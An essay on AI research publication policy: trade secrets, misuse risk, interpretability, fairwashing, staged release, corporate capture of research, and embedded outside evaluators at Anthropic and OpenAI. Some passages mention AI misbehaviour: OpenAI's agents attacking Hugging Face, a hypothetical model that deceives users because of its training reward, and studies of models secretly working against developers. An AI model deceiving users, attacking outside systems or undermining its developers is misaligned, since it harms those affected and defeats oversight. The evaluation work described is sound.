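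The line is harder to draw for interpretability research. A tool that reveals that an image classifier recognises rabbits by the lawn helps engineers at any company fix the classifier. Better tools could help a rival find faults faster, so a company has some commercial reason to keep them secret. A detailed study of a closed model might also reveal parts of its design, such as how many layers it has or what each layer does. Companies can often avoid this second problem by demonstrating the method on a model that is already public, as Google did with its Gemma Scope tools. Google gave those tools away while competing with OpenAI, so its managers evidently didn't expect rivals to gain much from them, or expected Google to gain more from outsiders' work with them.

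Some findings would only embarrass the company. DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was also reluctant to release work showing Gemini doing worse than its competitors. Publishing such a result can reduce sales, but the transformer argument is about research that others would copy, and a poor test score gives them nothing to copy. Secrecy here protects sales to customers who might have chosen differently if they had known. The same reasoning would let a carmaker hide its crash test results because it needs the revenue to develop better brakes.

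A company can protect real trade secrets with much narrower restrictions than a lifetime ban on criticism. Google already checks for them in its standard publication review, and confidentiality agreements protect them after staff leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred staff from criticising Google for life. Such a ban covers even criticism that reveals nothing a competitor could use. In November 2026 Google said that the restriction would no longer apply to new hires once they left. It didn't change existing contracts, although an executive had told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave.

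Labs have also cited trade secrets as a reason to control what other people write. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable concern when an evaluator can see how a model works inside. A lab could address it by asking the evaluator to remove specific technical details from a draft, without controlling the evaluator's conclusions.

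A better commercial argument for hiding embarrassing results is that publishing them can discourage companies from testing their products. Suppose two companies sell equally biased hiring software. One measures the bias and publishes the result, and the other never checks. Customers who read the news will tend to buy from the second company because its record seems clean. Managers at the first will learn that measuring bias loses them business, and they may not fund the next study. If the company could keep bad results secret, it would have less to fear from testing, and its engineers could still fix the problems they found. The disadvantage of testing would also shrink if both companies had to publish.

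## The case for holding back research that could do harm

A company may also withhold research because someone could use it to hurt people. This reason doesn't depend on sales, so it applies equally to a university or a charity. Scientists in some other fields already accept it. For example, people who work on nuclear security or dangerous viruses are generally more careful about what they publish than people who look for software flaws.

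### Openness and the race between labs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected openness to do mostly good in the near term, because free software and ideas let more people build useful things. He worried about a later stage, when labs are close to building AI that matches or exceeds humans' general abilities. If every lab knows the same algorithms, labs differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader.

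If open publication shrinks the leading lab's lead, the lab may be unable to stop for safety work. Bostrom imagines a lab that has a working system but needs another six months to make it controllable. If the lab is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, it can do the work and still finish first. But if publication has cut its lead to two months, the rival will have a working system four months before the leader's is safe, and may release it without the safety work. The leader has a similar problem if the safeguard makes its system much slower than a rival's unsafe one.

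Bostrom also saw advantages in openness at this stage. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outsiders help with safety. He thought outside help might matter more for safety than for performance, because developers soon notice when a system performs badly but can fool themselves for longer about whether it is safe.

He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. Sharing algorithms and source code could make the race closer, but openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much other information. Most fairness research easily meets that condition, but interpretability research may not, because someone who understands how a network works may also see how to improve it.

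Bostrom considered a policy of publishing freely at first and withholding results later, because results published long before the final stage will probably have spread by then anyway. But a lab that reserves the right to become secretive can't credibly promise to share advanced AI. It would also have to recognise the final stage when it arrived, and its managers would have commercial reasons to identify it too early or too late.

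### Attackers, defenders and repairs

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied deliberate misuse. They noticed that AI researchers on both sides of the debate had borrowed their arguments from computer security. There, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, waits a few weeks, and then publishes. This works because the maker can often write a fix quickly, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

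In other fields, publication can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

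Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more:

- **Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway.** They may discover it themselves or learn it from one another.
- **Whether attackers can use it.** They have to find the paper, understand it, and supply whatever money, skill and equipment it leaves out. They may also be able to turn defensive knowledge to their own purposes.
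- **Whether defenders need the publication, and can use it.** A warning achieves little if everybody already knows about the danger.
- **How many more people will work on a defence** once the result is public.
- **Whether a good defence exists.**
- **How hard the defence is to spread.** One company can change its own website in an afternoon, but it can't change the habits of millions of people.

The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the result but not skilled enough to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". A government with its own AI researchers may be above it, and a petty fraudster who can't follow the paper is below it.

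Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten labs each publish because the other nine might, the result is public this year, although all ten might have preferred to wait.

Suppose a lab finds a flaw in a widely used AI system that attackers would discover on their own in 3 months and defenders would need 12 months to repair. If the lab publishes today, attackers can exploit the flaw for 12 months. If it warns only the defenders, attackers can exploit it for 9 months, from month 3 to month 12. If it tells nobody, the defenders start work when the attacks begin in month 3 and finish in month 15, so attackers again have 12 months to exploit the flaw.

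Now swap the numbers, so that attackers need 12 months to find the flaw and defenders need 3 to repair it.

| What the lab does | Attackers need 3 months, repair takes 12 | Attackers need 12 months, repair takes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 12 months of exposure | 3 months |
| Warns only the defenders | 9 months | None |
| Tells nobody | 12 months | 3 months |

With the original numbers, secrecy shortens the exposure by only 3 months. If publicity would bring in enough extra engineers to finish the repair in 8 months instead of 12, the lab should publish at once, because 8 months of exposure is better than the 9 months under secrecy. With the numbers swapped, publishing at once can't be the best choice, and the lab should warn the defenders and publish when the repair is in place 3 months later. In general, immediate publication is better only if it shortens the repair by more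 than the time attackers would need to find the flaw themselves.

The example assumes that a repair exists, and Shevlane and Dafoe's main argument is that for AI one often won't. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be removed with a software update. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it would require monitoring private calls. When there is no repair, publication has little defensive value, and delaying it at least postpones the harm.

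Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications with potential for misuse would make security worse, and that this happens more often than in computer security. But they compared only the effects on security, leaving out economic growth, scientific progress and how openness lets outsiders see what labs are working on. They warn against using their framework alone to set publication rules.

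### Interpretability and the risk of faster progress

The usual worry about interpretability research is that other labs will use it to build more capable AI sooner. The debate is mostly about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps of a network's internal computation. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out both sides in a 2023 essay, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, which readers debated at length.

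The case for publishing is that making advanced AI safe probably requires many people to build on one another's work. Publication also brings newcomers into the field and exposes mistakes. The case against is that understanding a system makes it easier to improve. An interpretability finding might directly suggest a better design, give someone else the idea for one, or help engineers see sooner whether a change has worked.

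The standard example is *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), a paper on a new design for language models. A transformer compares every word with every other, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about the paper, explains that the new design replaces this step with one whose computation grows roughly as n log n, where n is the length. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, the computation needed to compare all the words rises 100-fold, while the computation needed for the alternative rises about 13-fold.

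The designers credited Anthropic's published research on induction heads as an inspiration. An induction head is a mechanism inside a transformer that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that came next then will come next again. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the network reaches "Marie" a second time, the induction head makes "Curie" a more likely prediction. This finding helps anyone trying to replace the transformer's comparison step, because it identifies a job that the replacement must also do. Hyena, a follow-up, drew on the same research.

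Published interpretability research has helped people who were trying to build better models, but it is less clear whether it has improved the best ones. A commenter on the forum post knew of no gain credited to interpretability that had yet contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Clever designs often lose their advantage once engineers make models much larger. But the commenter found this record only somewhat reassuring, because a single advance that did last could have a very large effect.

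It is hard to tell how many more cases 2025 and 2026 have added, partly because people disagree about what counts. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, credits the study of attention, the transformer's comparison step, with "numerous fundamental improvements". Its examples include work on attention sinks, words that a model weights heavily although they seem to carry little meaning. If that is right, Hungry Hungry Hippos is no longer an isolated example. But the post counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability. Those engineers may have been trying to improve models from the start, and a rule for interpretability teams wouldn't have covered their work.

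Both sides of the 2023 debate accepted that far more people work on making AI capable than on interpretability. Opponents of publishing concluded that the larger group would find most of the uses for any new insight. Supporters concluded that publishing would help the smaller field much more, because the larger one already had plenty of ideas. A reply to the forum post explained the supporters' reasoning. People already know several ways to solve an easy problem, so another adds little, but a workable approach to a hard problem may be very valuable. This favours publication if safety is the harder problem, as many on both sides believed.

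A more serious objection is that as interpretability research becomes more useful for safety, it may also become more useful for building stronger systems. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's essay wrote that interpretability was harmless because it wasn't yet any good. He wanted tools that would let him understand AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, well enough to write out its method by hand. He expected that anyone with such tools could build stronger systems as well as safer ones. If he is right, the mild effects of past publications are weak evidence about the effects of future ones.

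Another reader thought people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy because they imagine that one brilliant insight will solve interpretability. Useful tools usually improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. That reader would accept capabilities arriving six months early if everybody could then look inside their models. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues give an example of what open criticism can do in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model, and a third study found that each was partly right but differences in method made them impossible to compare directly.

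Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. They would publish low-risk work widely, such as further evidence for a known finding or methods that detect whether a model represents a particular concept. If research produced a fundamental insight into why networks work, they would first show it to a small circle of trusted people.

This advice is harder for a company to follow than for an independent researcher. A company's trusted circle probably includes staff who build its next model. If it withholds an insight from rivals but passes it to its product teams, the capability gain still happens and the company keeps the advantage for itself. One contributor to the essay proposed a research community whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use the results to make AI more capable. A company that cites this risk should be willing to make the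 same promise about its own models.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, consider mechanistic interpretability "relatively unproblematic to publish". They contrast it with some research on adversarial robustness, which studies how well AI systems withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail. Publishing the details of a safeguard may help attackers get round it. They make this judgement in a footnote and don't argue for it at length, but it fits the framework, because a safeguard's weak point is specific and immediately useful to an attacker, whereas most interpretability findings need a lot of further work before anyone can do much with them.

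### Fairwashing

Fairness research rarely gives anyone a new way to cause harm. The main worry is fairwashing, which means using fairness measures or explanations to make an unfair system look fair.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay. It approves 50 people in each group and publishes only its result on demographic parity, which truthfully shows that it treats the groups identically by that standard. But it chose carefully in group A, where 45 of the 50 approved applicants would repay, and almost at random in group B, where only 25 would. By the standard of equal opportunity, the lender treats the groups differently, because it approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in group A and 50% in group B.

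Explanations can mislead in a similar way. A lender's model might rely heavily on postcodes, which often reveal ethnicity, while the lender publishes a short set of rules that mentions only income and debts. The rules might look like a good summary because they match the model's decisions for 95 applicants in 100, but the other 5 may be the people the model rejects because of where they live.

Keeping fairness research secret would do very little to prevent this. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the company is the attacker, and the defenders are regulators, journalists and rejected applicants. A large company employs specialists who already know the measures, but the defenders depend on published research. They need several measures to notice that a company has picked a flattering one. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works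 with companies and researchers, warns that companies might also discuss minor risks to distract from those in their core business.

The one good reason to hold back part of a fairness study is that a developer who has every test question can train a model to answer those questions well without making it fairer. Hobbhahn and Chan raise the same problem for tests of whether an AI system deceives people. An auditor with 1,000 test sentences could publish the method and 500 sentences, and keep the rest private. If the model treats identity terms unequally in 2% of the public sentences and 14% of the private ones, the developer has probably trained it to do well on the public ones.

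A careless rule about risk could also flag fairness research by mistake. In a white paper, Partnership on AI suggests sorting AI research into risk levels, and one of its signs of higher risk is that a study "involves protected characteristics", such as ethnicity or sex, as almost every fairness study does. Partnership on AI says that such work isn't inherently problematic and only deserves more scrutiny, but a company that already wants to delay an awkward fairness paper could use that scrutiny to do so.

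### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Staged release is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). OpenAI wrote in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. It released those versions over the next nine months, starting with 355 million parameters in May, then 774 million and finally 1.5 billion.

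The delay was supposed to give researchers time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and to let society get used to such models. OpenAI wrote that it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far", which contributed to its decision to release the larger versions. We can't tell from this whether staged release worked, because we would expect little misuse either if the delay had given people time to prepare or if the model had never been very dangerous.

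Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that it was futile for OpenAI to withhold the model. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Software companies can often repair a flaw in that time, but nobody can teach the public to recognise machine-written text in a month. The students showed that people with their skills could copy the model, but not that an ordinary spammer could. Once they had published their version, spammers could use it without having to copy the model themselves.

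A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and develop defences. The team published the code but at first gave the larger trained models only to researchers who asked by email. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against misuse.

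A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. By comparison, it says that serious research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years.

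A lab can't release a research finding in several sizes, as it can a model, but it can publish the result first and the full method, code and trained model later. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that each part helps different people. Skilled readers can rebuild the code from a good paper, so withholding it mainly stops the less skilled. Withholding a trained model stops people who can't afford to train one. Neither step would do much about the main worry over interpretability research, because rival labs have both skill and money. Hungry Hungry Hippos used an idea from Anthropic's research, and ideas become available as soon as a paper is published.

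### Partnership on AI's six recommendations

Partnership on AI published its white paper in May 2021, five months after Gebru left Google. It gives two recommendations each to researchers, to the people who manage them, and to conferences and journals:

1. Researchers should report more in their papers: what is new and why they did the work, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power they used.
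2. Researchers should make it normal to discuss those consequences with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a team can still change its plans.
4. Research leaders should praise people who point out harms.
5. Conferences and journals should check, as part of peer review, whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should have a separate group of experts decide what to do about papers that pose a serious risk.

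The requested figures on computing power help a reader estimate how much time a delay would gain. Many people could copy a model that took $50,000 of computing to train, but very few could copy one that took $50 million.

For risky papers, the white paper recommends partial publication over rejection. Authors might remove some details, release the work in stages or share the code only with vetted people. The white paper also advises conferences not to base the decision only on how severe a risk the authors describe, because authors would then learn to describe less severe ones.

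The advice to research leaders is especially relevant to corporate labs. Google made its final decision on Gebru's paper after the researchers had sent it to a conference, when any objection was bound to cause a fight. If Google had reviewed the project at the start, it might have argued with the researchers about the plan instead of giving an order about a finished paper. Early review could also make suppression easier, because a manager who stops a study before it begins leaves no draft to leak. Partnership on AI partly addresses this risk by encouraging organisations to discuss their review process publicly.

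### "Risk" as a cover for commercial secrecy

Critics object that any company can call its secrets dangerous. Partnership on AI says companies may have legitimate safety reasons to withhold data or code, but concedes that outsiders find it difficult to tell these from an attempt to protect valuable technology. For example, outsiders can't easily tell whether a six-month embargo like DeepMind's protects a commercial lead or gives defenders time to fix a problem. Delaney and colleagues explain that the motives are easy to confuse because some safety research also makes AI systems more useful, so a company can lose an advantage by publishing it.

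The best reply is that a company with a real safety reason for withholding research can explain it. The company should be able to describe the kind of person who would misuse the result, estimate how soon that person would get the result anyway, and say what defenders will do during the delay and when the delay will end. It can usually also publish the conclusion, for example that a safeguard fails in 12% of tests, without revealing which tests.

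The risk of harm clearly doesn't justify some secrets. If a company hides the fact that its model makes more mistakes than a competitor's, it isn't keeping anything useful from attackers. It is also hard to see how anyone could have used Gebru's paper to do harm, and the objections in Dean's email concerned its scholarship, not any danger.

In less obvious cases, outsiders would need to see the research to judge the company's explanation. Partnership on AI suggests that authors report any edits their company made to a paper, though it admits it doesn't know how to enforce this. Readers would then at least know that the company had removed a paragraph, and could ask why.

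*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a new model. In an ordinary staged release, the company chooses the testers, who may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board would remove much of that fear. But it would control only access to models, so a company could still cite risk to withhold a paper without showing it to the board.

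## The case for taking the decision out of the company's hands

Most people who favour open publication, commercial secrecy or caution assume that the company will choose what to release. Critics of corporate research object to that assumption. Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 studies of its products, of which 60 turn out well for the company and 40 badly. If managers release 55 of the good results and 5 of the bad ones, 92% of the published papers will report good news. The public will then have the wrong idea of the products, even if every paper is accurate.

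Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google and later became president of the messaging service Signal, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the tech industry's dominance of AI research threatens to deprive policymakers and the public of knowledge about AI's costs just when they most need it. She wrote that the companies are "startlingly well positioned to shape what we do—and do not—know about AI".

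Whittaker also distrusts much of the fairness research that companies do release. In extracts that the French sociologist Casilli sent to a mailing list, she accuses companies of funding their weakest critics and of treating discrimination as a problem of "buggy" engineering. She says this makes engineers the judges of bias and shuts out scholars and advocates without training in computer science. In her view, a company could publish every fairness paper its staff wrote and still mislead people about the causes of discrimination.

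### The tobacco industry's 2,600 papers

In 1954, when Americans were starting to read about smoking and lung cancer, the tobacco companies founded a committee to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, was boasting of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, point out that these numbers were true. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. The council's grants were still useful in court. In 1990, jurors in a Mississippi trial over cigarettes saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

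Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar use of numbers in Google's announcements of 75 responsible AI papers in 2019 and 200 in 2020. The comparison works for the counts, since readers can't tell from either total which questions the funder avoided. It works less well for the research itself, because Google's researchers did publish on awkward subjects, such as the failure of popular explanation methods.

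The tobacco companies' motives came out only when litigation forced them to hand over internal documents. Nobody has comparable documents from the technology industry, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that the industry intends to influence academics. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes. Academics who read early drafts of their paper insisted that peer review would protect the field, but medicine had peer review too.

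### Company money in universities

Someone who doubts a company's own papers might turn to university researchers, so Abdalla and Abdalla checked how many of them had taken company money. They listed the tenure-track research staff in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. If a website had too little information, they recorded the answer as unknown.

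| Computer science faculty | Company funding | None | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Critics of the industry tend to remember that 58% of ethics researchers had company funding, but that figure leaves out 16 people whose funding is unknown. The share would be 39% if none of them had company funding and 71% if all of them did. The share is also the same for everyone who works on AI, so the table gives no evidence that companies single out ethicists.

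The numbers rise sharply when Abdalla and Abdalla also count anyone who ever worked for one of the companies, even as an intern or consultant, or received company money as a student. By that definition, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with enough information had a tie to the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with such a tie.

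These figures show that financial contact is common at four elite universities, but not that it changes what people write, because Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare the papers of funded and unfunded researchers. They also counted a small award from ten years ago the same as a grant that pays for a whole lab today. Mohamed Abdalla is himself a counterexample to any simple link between money and opinions, since he had been an intern at Google and would have counted as tied to the industry in his own study.

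Abdalla and Abdalla argue that incentives can shape research even when everyone is honest. A professor who needs a grant will tend to propose questions that interest the funder, and over the years the field will study those questions more than others. Google has used similar reasoning. When the Campaign for Accountability criticised its funding of academics, Google questioned the group's work because Oracle, a rival, had paid for it.

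They would let companies keep funding technical work but want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent. Fairness research would be hard to classify under this rule. The equal opportunity standard of Hardt and colleagues, for instance, is both a mathematical definition and a claim about how lenders should treat people.

### An audit the company paid for

FAccT is the leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several charitable foundations. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey of the conference's community, found that industry influence was a major concern. One respondent wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

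*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) uses as its example a 2021 FAccT paper in which a Northeastern University team audited hiring software sold by Pymetrics. The software gives job applicants short tests and scores how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics had paid the university team and set the criteria, and four of the paper's eight authors, including its chief executive, worked for the company.

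The audit tested Pymetrics's screening software against the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines. If 50 of every 100 men pass the screening, at least 40 of every 100 women must pass. The software met this standard, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited". But the rule, like demographic parity, doesn't check whether the people who pass are qualified. Young and colleagues complain that the auditors never challenged the company's choice of measure.

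Young and colleagues did not find an error in the audit, and they accept that an independent team might have reached the same result. The audit paper disclosed its funding and stated that Pymetrics hadn't altered the methods or results. Young and colleagues themselves disclosed that they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor socially. Their strongest point is that they think the audit's authors were unlikely to have submitted the paper if the software had failed, and readers have no way to check.

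Funding disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a paper, but it doesn't get an unpublished paper released. Starting in 2022, FAccT asked authors for more detailed funding disclosures. Young and colleagues wanted the conference to go further, with a field-wide registry of research funding and a much larger place at the conference for activists and people harmed by algorithms.

### Why medicine can test for sponsor bias

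*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers favoured the product more often than studies with other sponsors did.

Researchers can compare drug trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by public bodies. Suppose 80 of 100 manufacturer-funded trials favour the new drug, compared with 60 of 100 publicly funded trials. Researchers can then ask what explains the difference. Manufacturers may have picked more promising drugs, so comparing trials of the same drug is especially informative. Young and colleagues cite earlier reviews which found that company trials can be rigorous and still produce a slanted literature, because companies choose which trials to publish and how to interpret them.

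Few independent studies exist to compare with AI companies' own. Many hospitals can test the same pill, but only Google can study Gemini's internal computation in full. Researchers also lack an agreed outcome, such as deaths in drug trials, and two studies may measure fairness differently. AI labs don't register their fairness studies, whereas medical researchers enter many trials in public registries before the trials start, so that others can notice when the results never appear.

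Researchers could attempt a partial test with models that anyone can download, by comparing what the developer's staff and outsiders report about the same model on the same measure. This would leave out the closed models that most people use, where a company has the most control over what the public learns.

### Independence can cost access

The main reply to the critics is that research done without the company's help may be independent but uninformed. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway wants independent testing, but her figures show how few people outside the companies could do it.

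Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets. In the Pymetrics audit, for example, the Northeastern team saw source code and details of the model's design that it wouldn't have seen if it had refused to cooperate. Academics often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for such access, and Young and colleagues warn that these agreements leave gaps in the published record.

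Testing a product from outside without permission is risky. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking AI companies for a legal "safe harbour". They feared that companies would ban their accounts or sue them for testing models' safety, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post story.

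The reply shows that somebody needs access, but not that whoever has it must let the company decide what to publish. Drug companies run their own trials too, but a regulator sets the rules. The remedies critics propose are all meant to separate access from control over publication.

### Publication rights and access to data

A company could give its ethics team a contractual right to publish. Managers might get 30 days to read a draft and could remove only listed kinds of information, such as trade secrets and personal data. After that the team could publish, even if managers disliked the conclusion. A rule like this would have settled in advance much of what Google and Gebru disagreed about.

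The team would still depend on the company for salaries, computing time and permission to begin a study. A manager unable to block a paper could still decline to replace the people who wrote it when they leave. Publication rights therefore protect finished research much better than proposed research.

The law can instead give outsiders access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants data applies to a national regulator. The applicant must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data. It can object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides.

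Under this procedure, a researcher might ask a platform how often it shows an advertisement for an engineering job to men and to women. The research must concern what the law calls systemic risks, which include discrimination, so many fairness studies could qualify. Article 40 is much less useful for interpretability. It doesn't give researchers a general right to examine the weights of a language model, and a company that sells AI models without running a very large platform or search engine may fall outside it.

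### Protection for whistleblowers

If the company won't publish a finding and outsiders can't get the data, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* describes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind wrote about the obstacles to doing so. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and complained that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

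California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this problem. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, whether to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports.

SB 53 offers little protection to someone with an unpublished fairness study. It defines a catastrophic risk by very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A speech recogniser that makes twice as many mistakes with one accent would fall far below that threshold. The law also protects only reports to officials and managers, so it would not protect an employee who gives a paper to a journal.

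### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

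Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants them. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read the full evidence and publish a conclusion. In principle, this answers the complaint that outsiders must choose between access and independence.

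By early October the companies and the evaluators were arguing over the terms. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators, one person said.

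The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the labs, said trade secrets can overlap with evidence about a model's risks. For example, an evaluator might find that a model deceives users because of a particular reward the company used in training. The reward may be a trade secret, but readers need to know about it to understand why the model deceives people and judge whether the company has fixed the fault.

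Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it said it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it removes confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much control this gives a company depends on how widely it defines "confidential".

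An investigation at OpenAI shows how a company can influence a report without having the power to veto it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the incident. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

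Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter in September demanding control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Two days after the investigation appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

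Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, started in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review, which gives a new evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

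According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But Anthropic chose METR and made the arrangement voluntarily, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms in detail.

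| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI picks the staff it can interview |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
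| Goodfire | The internal computation of models, including during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

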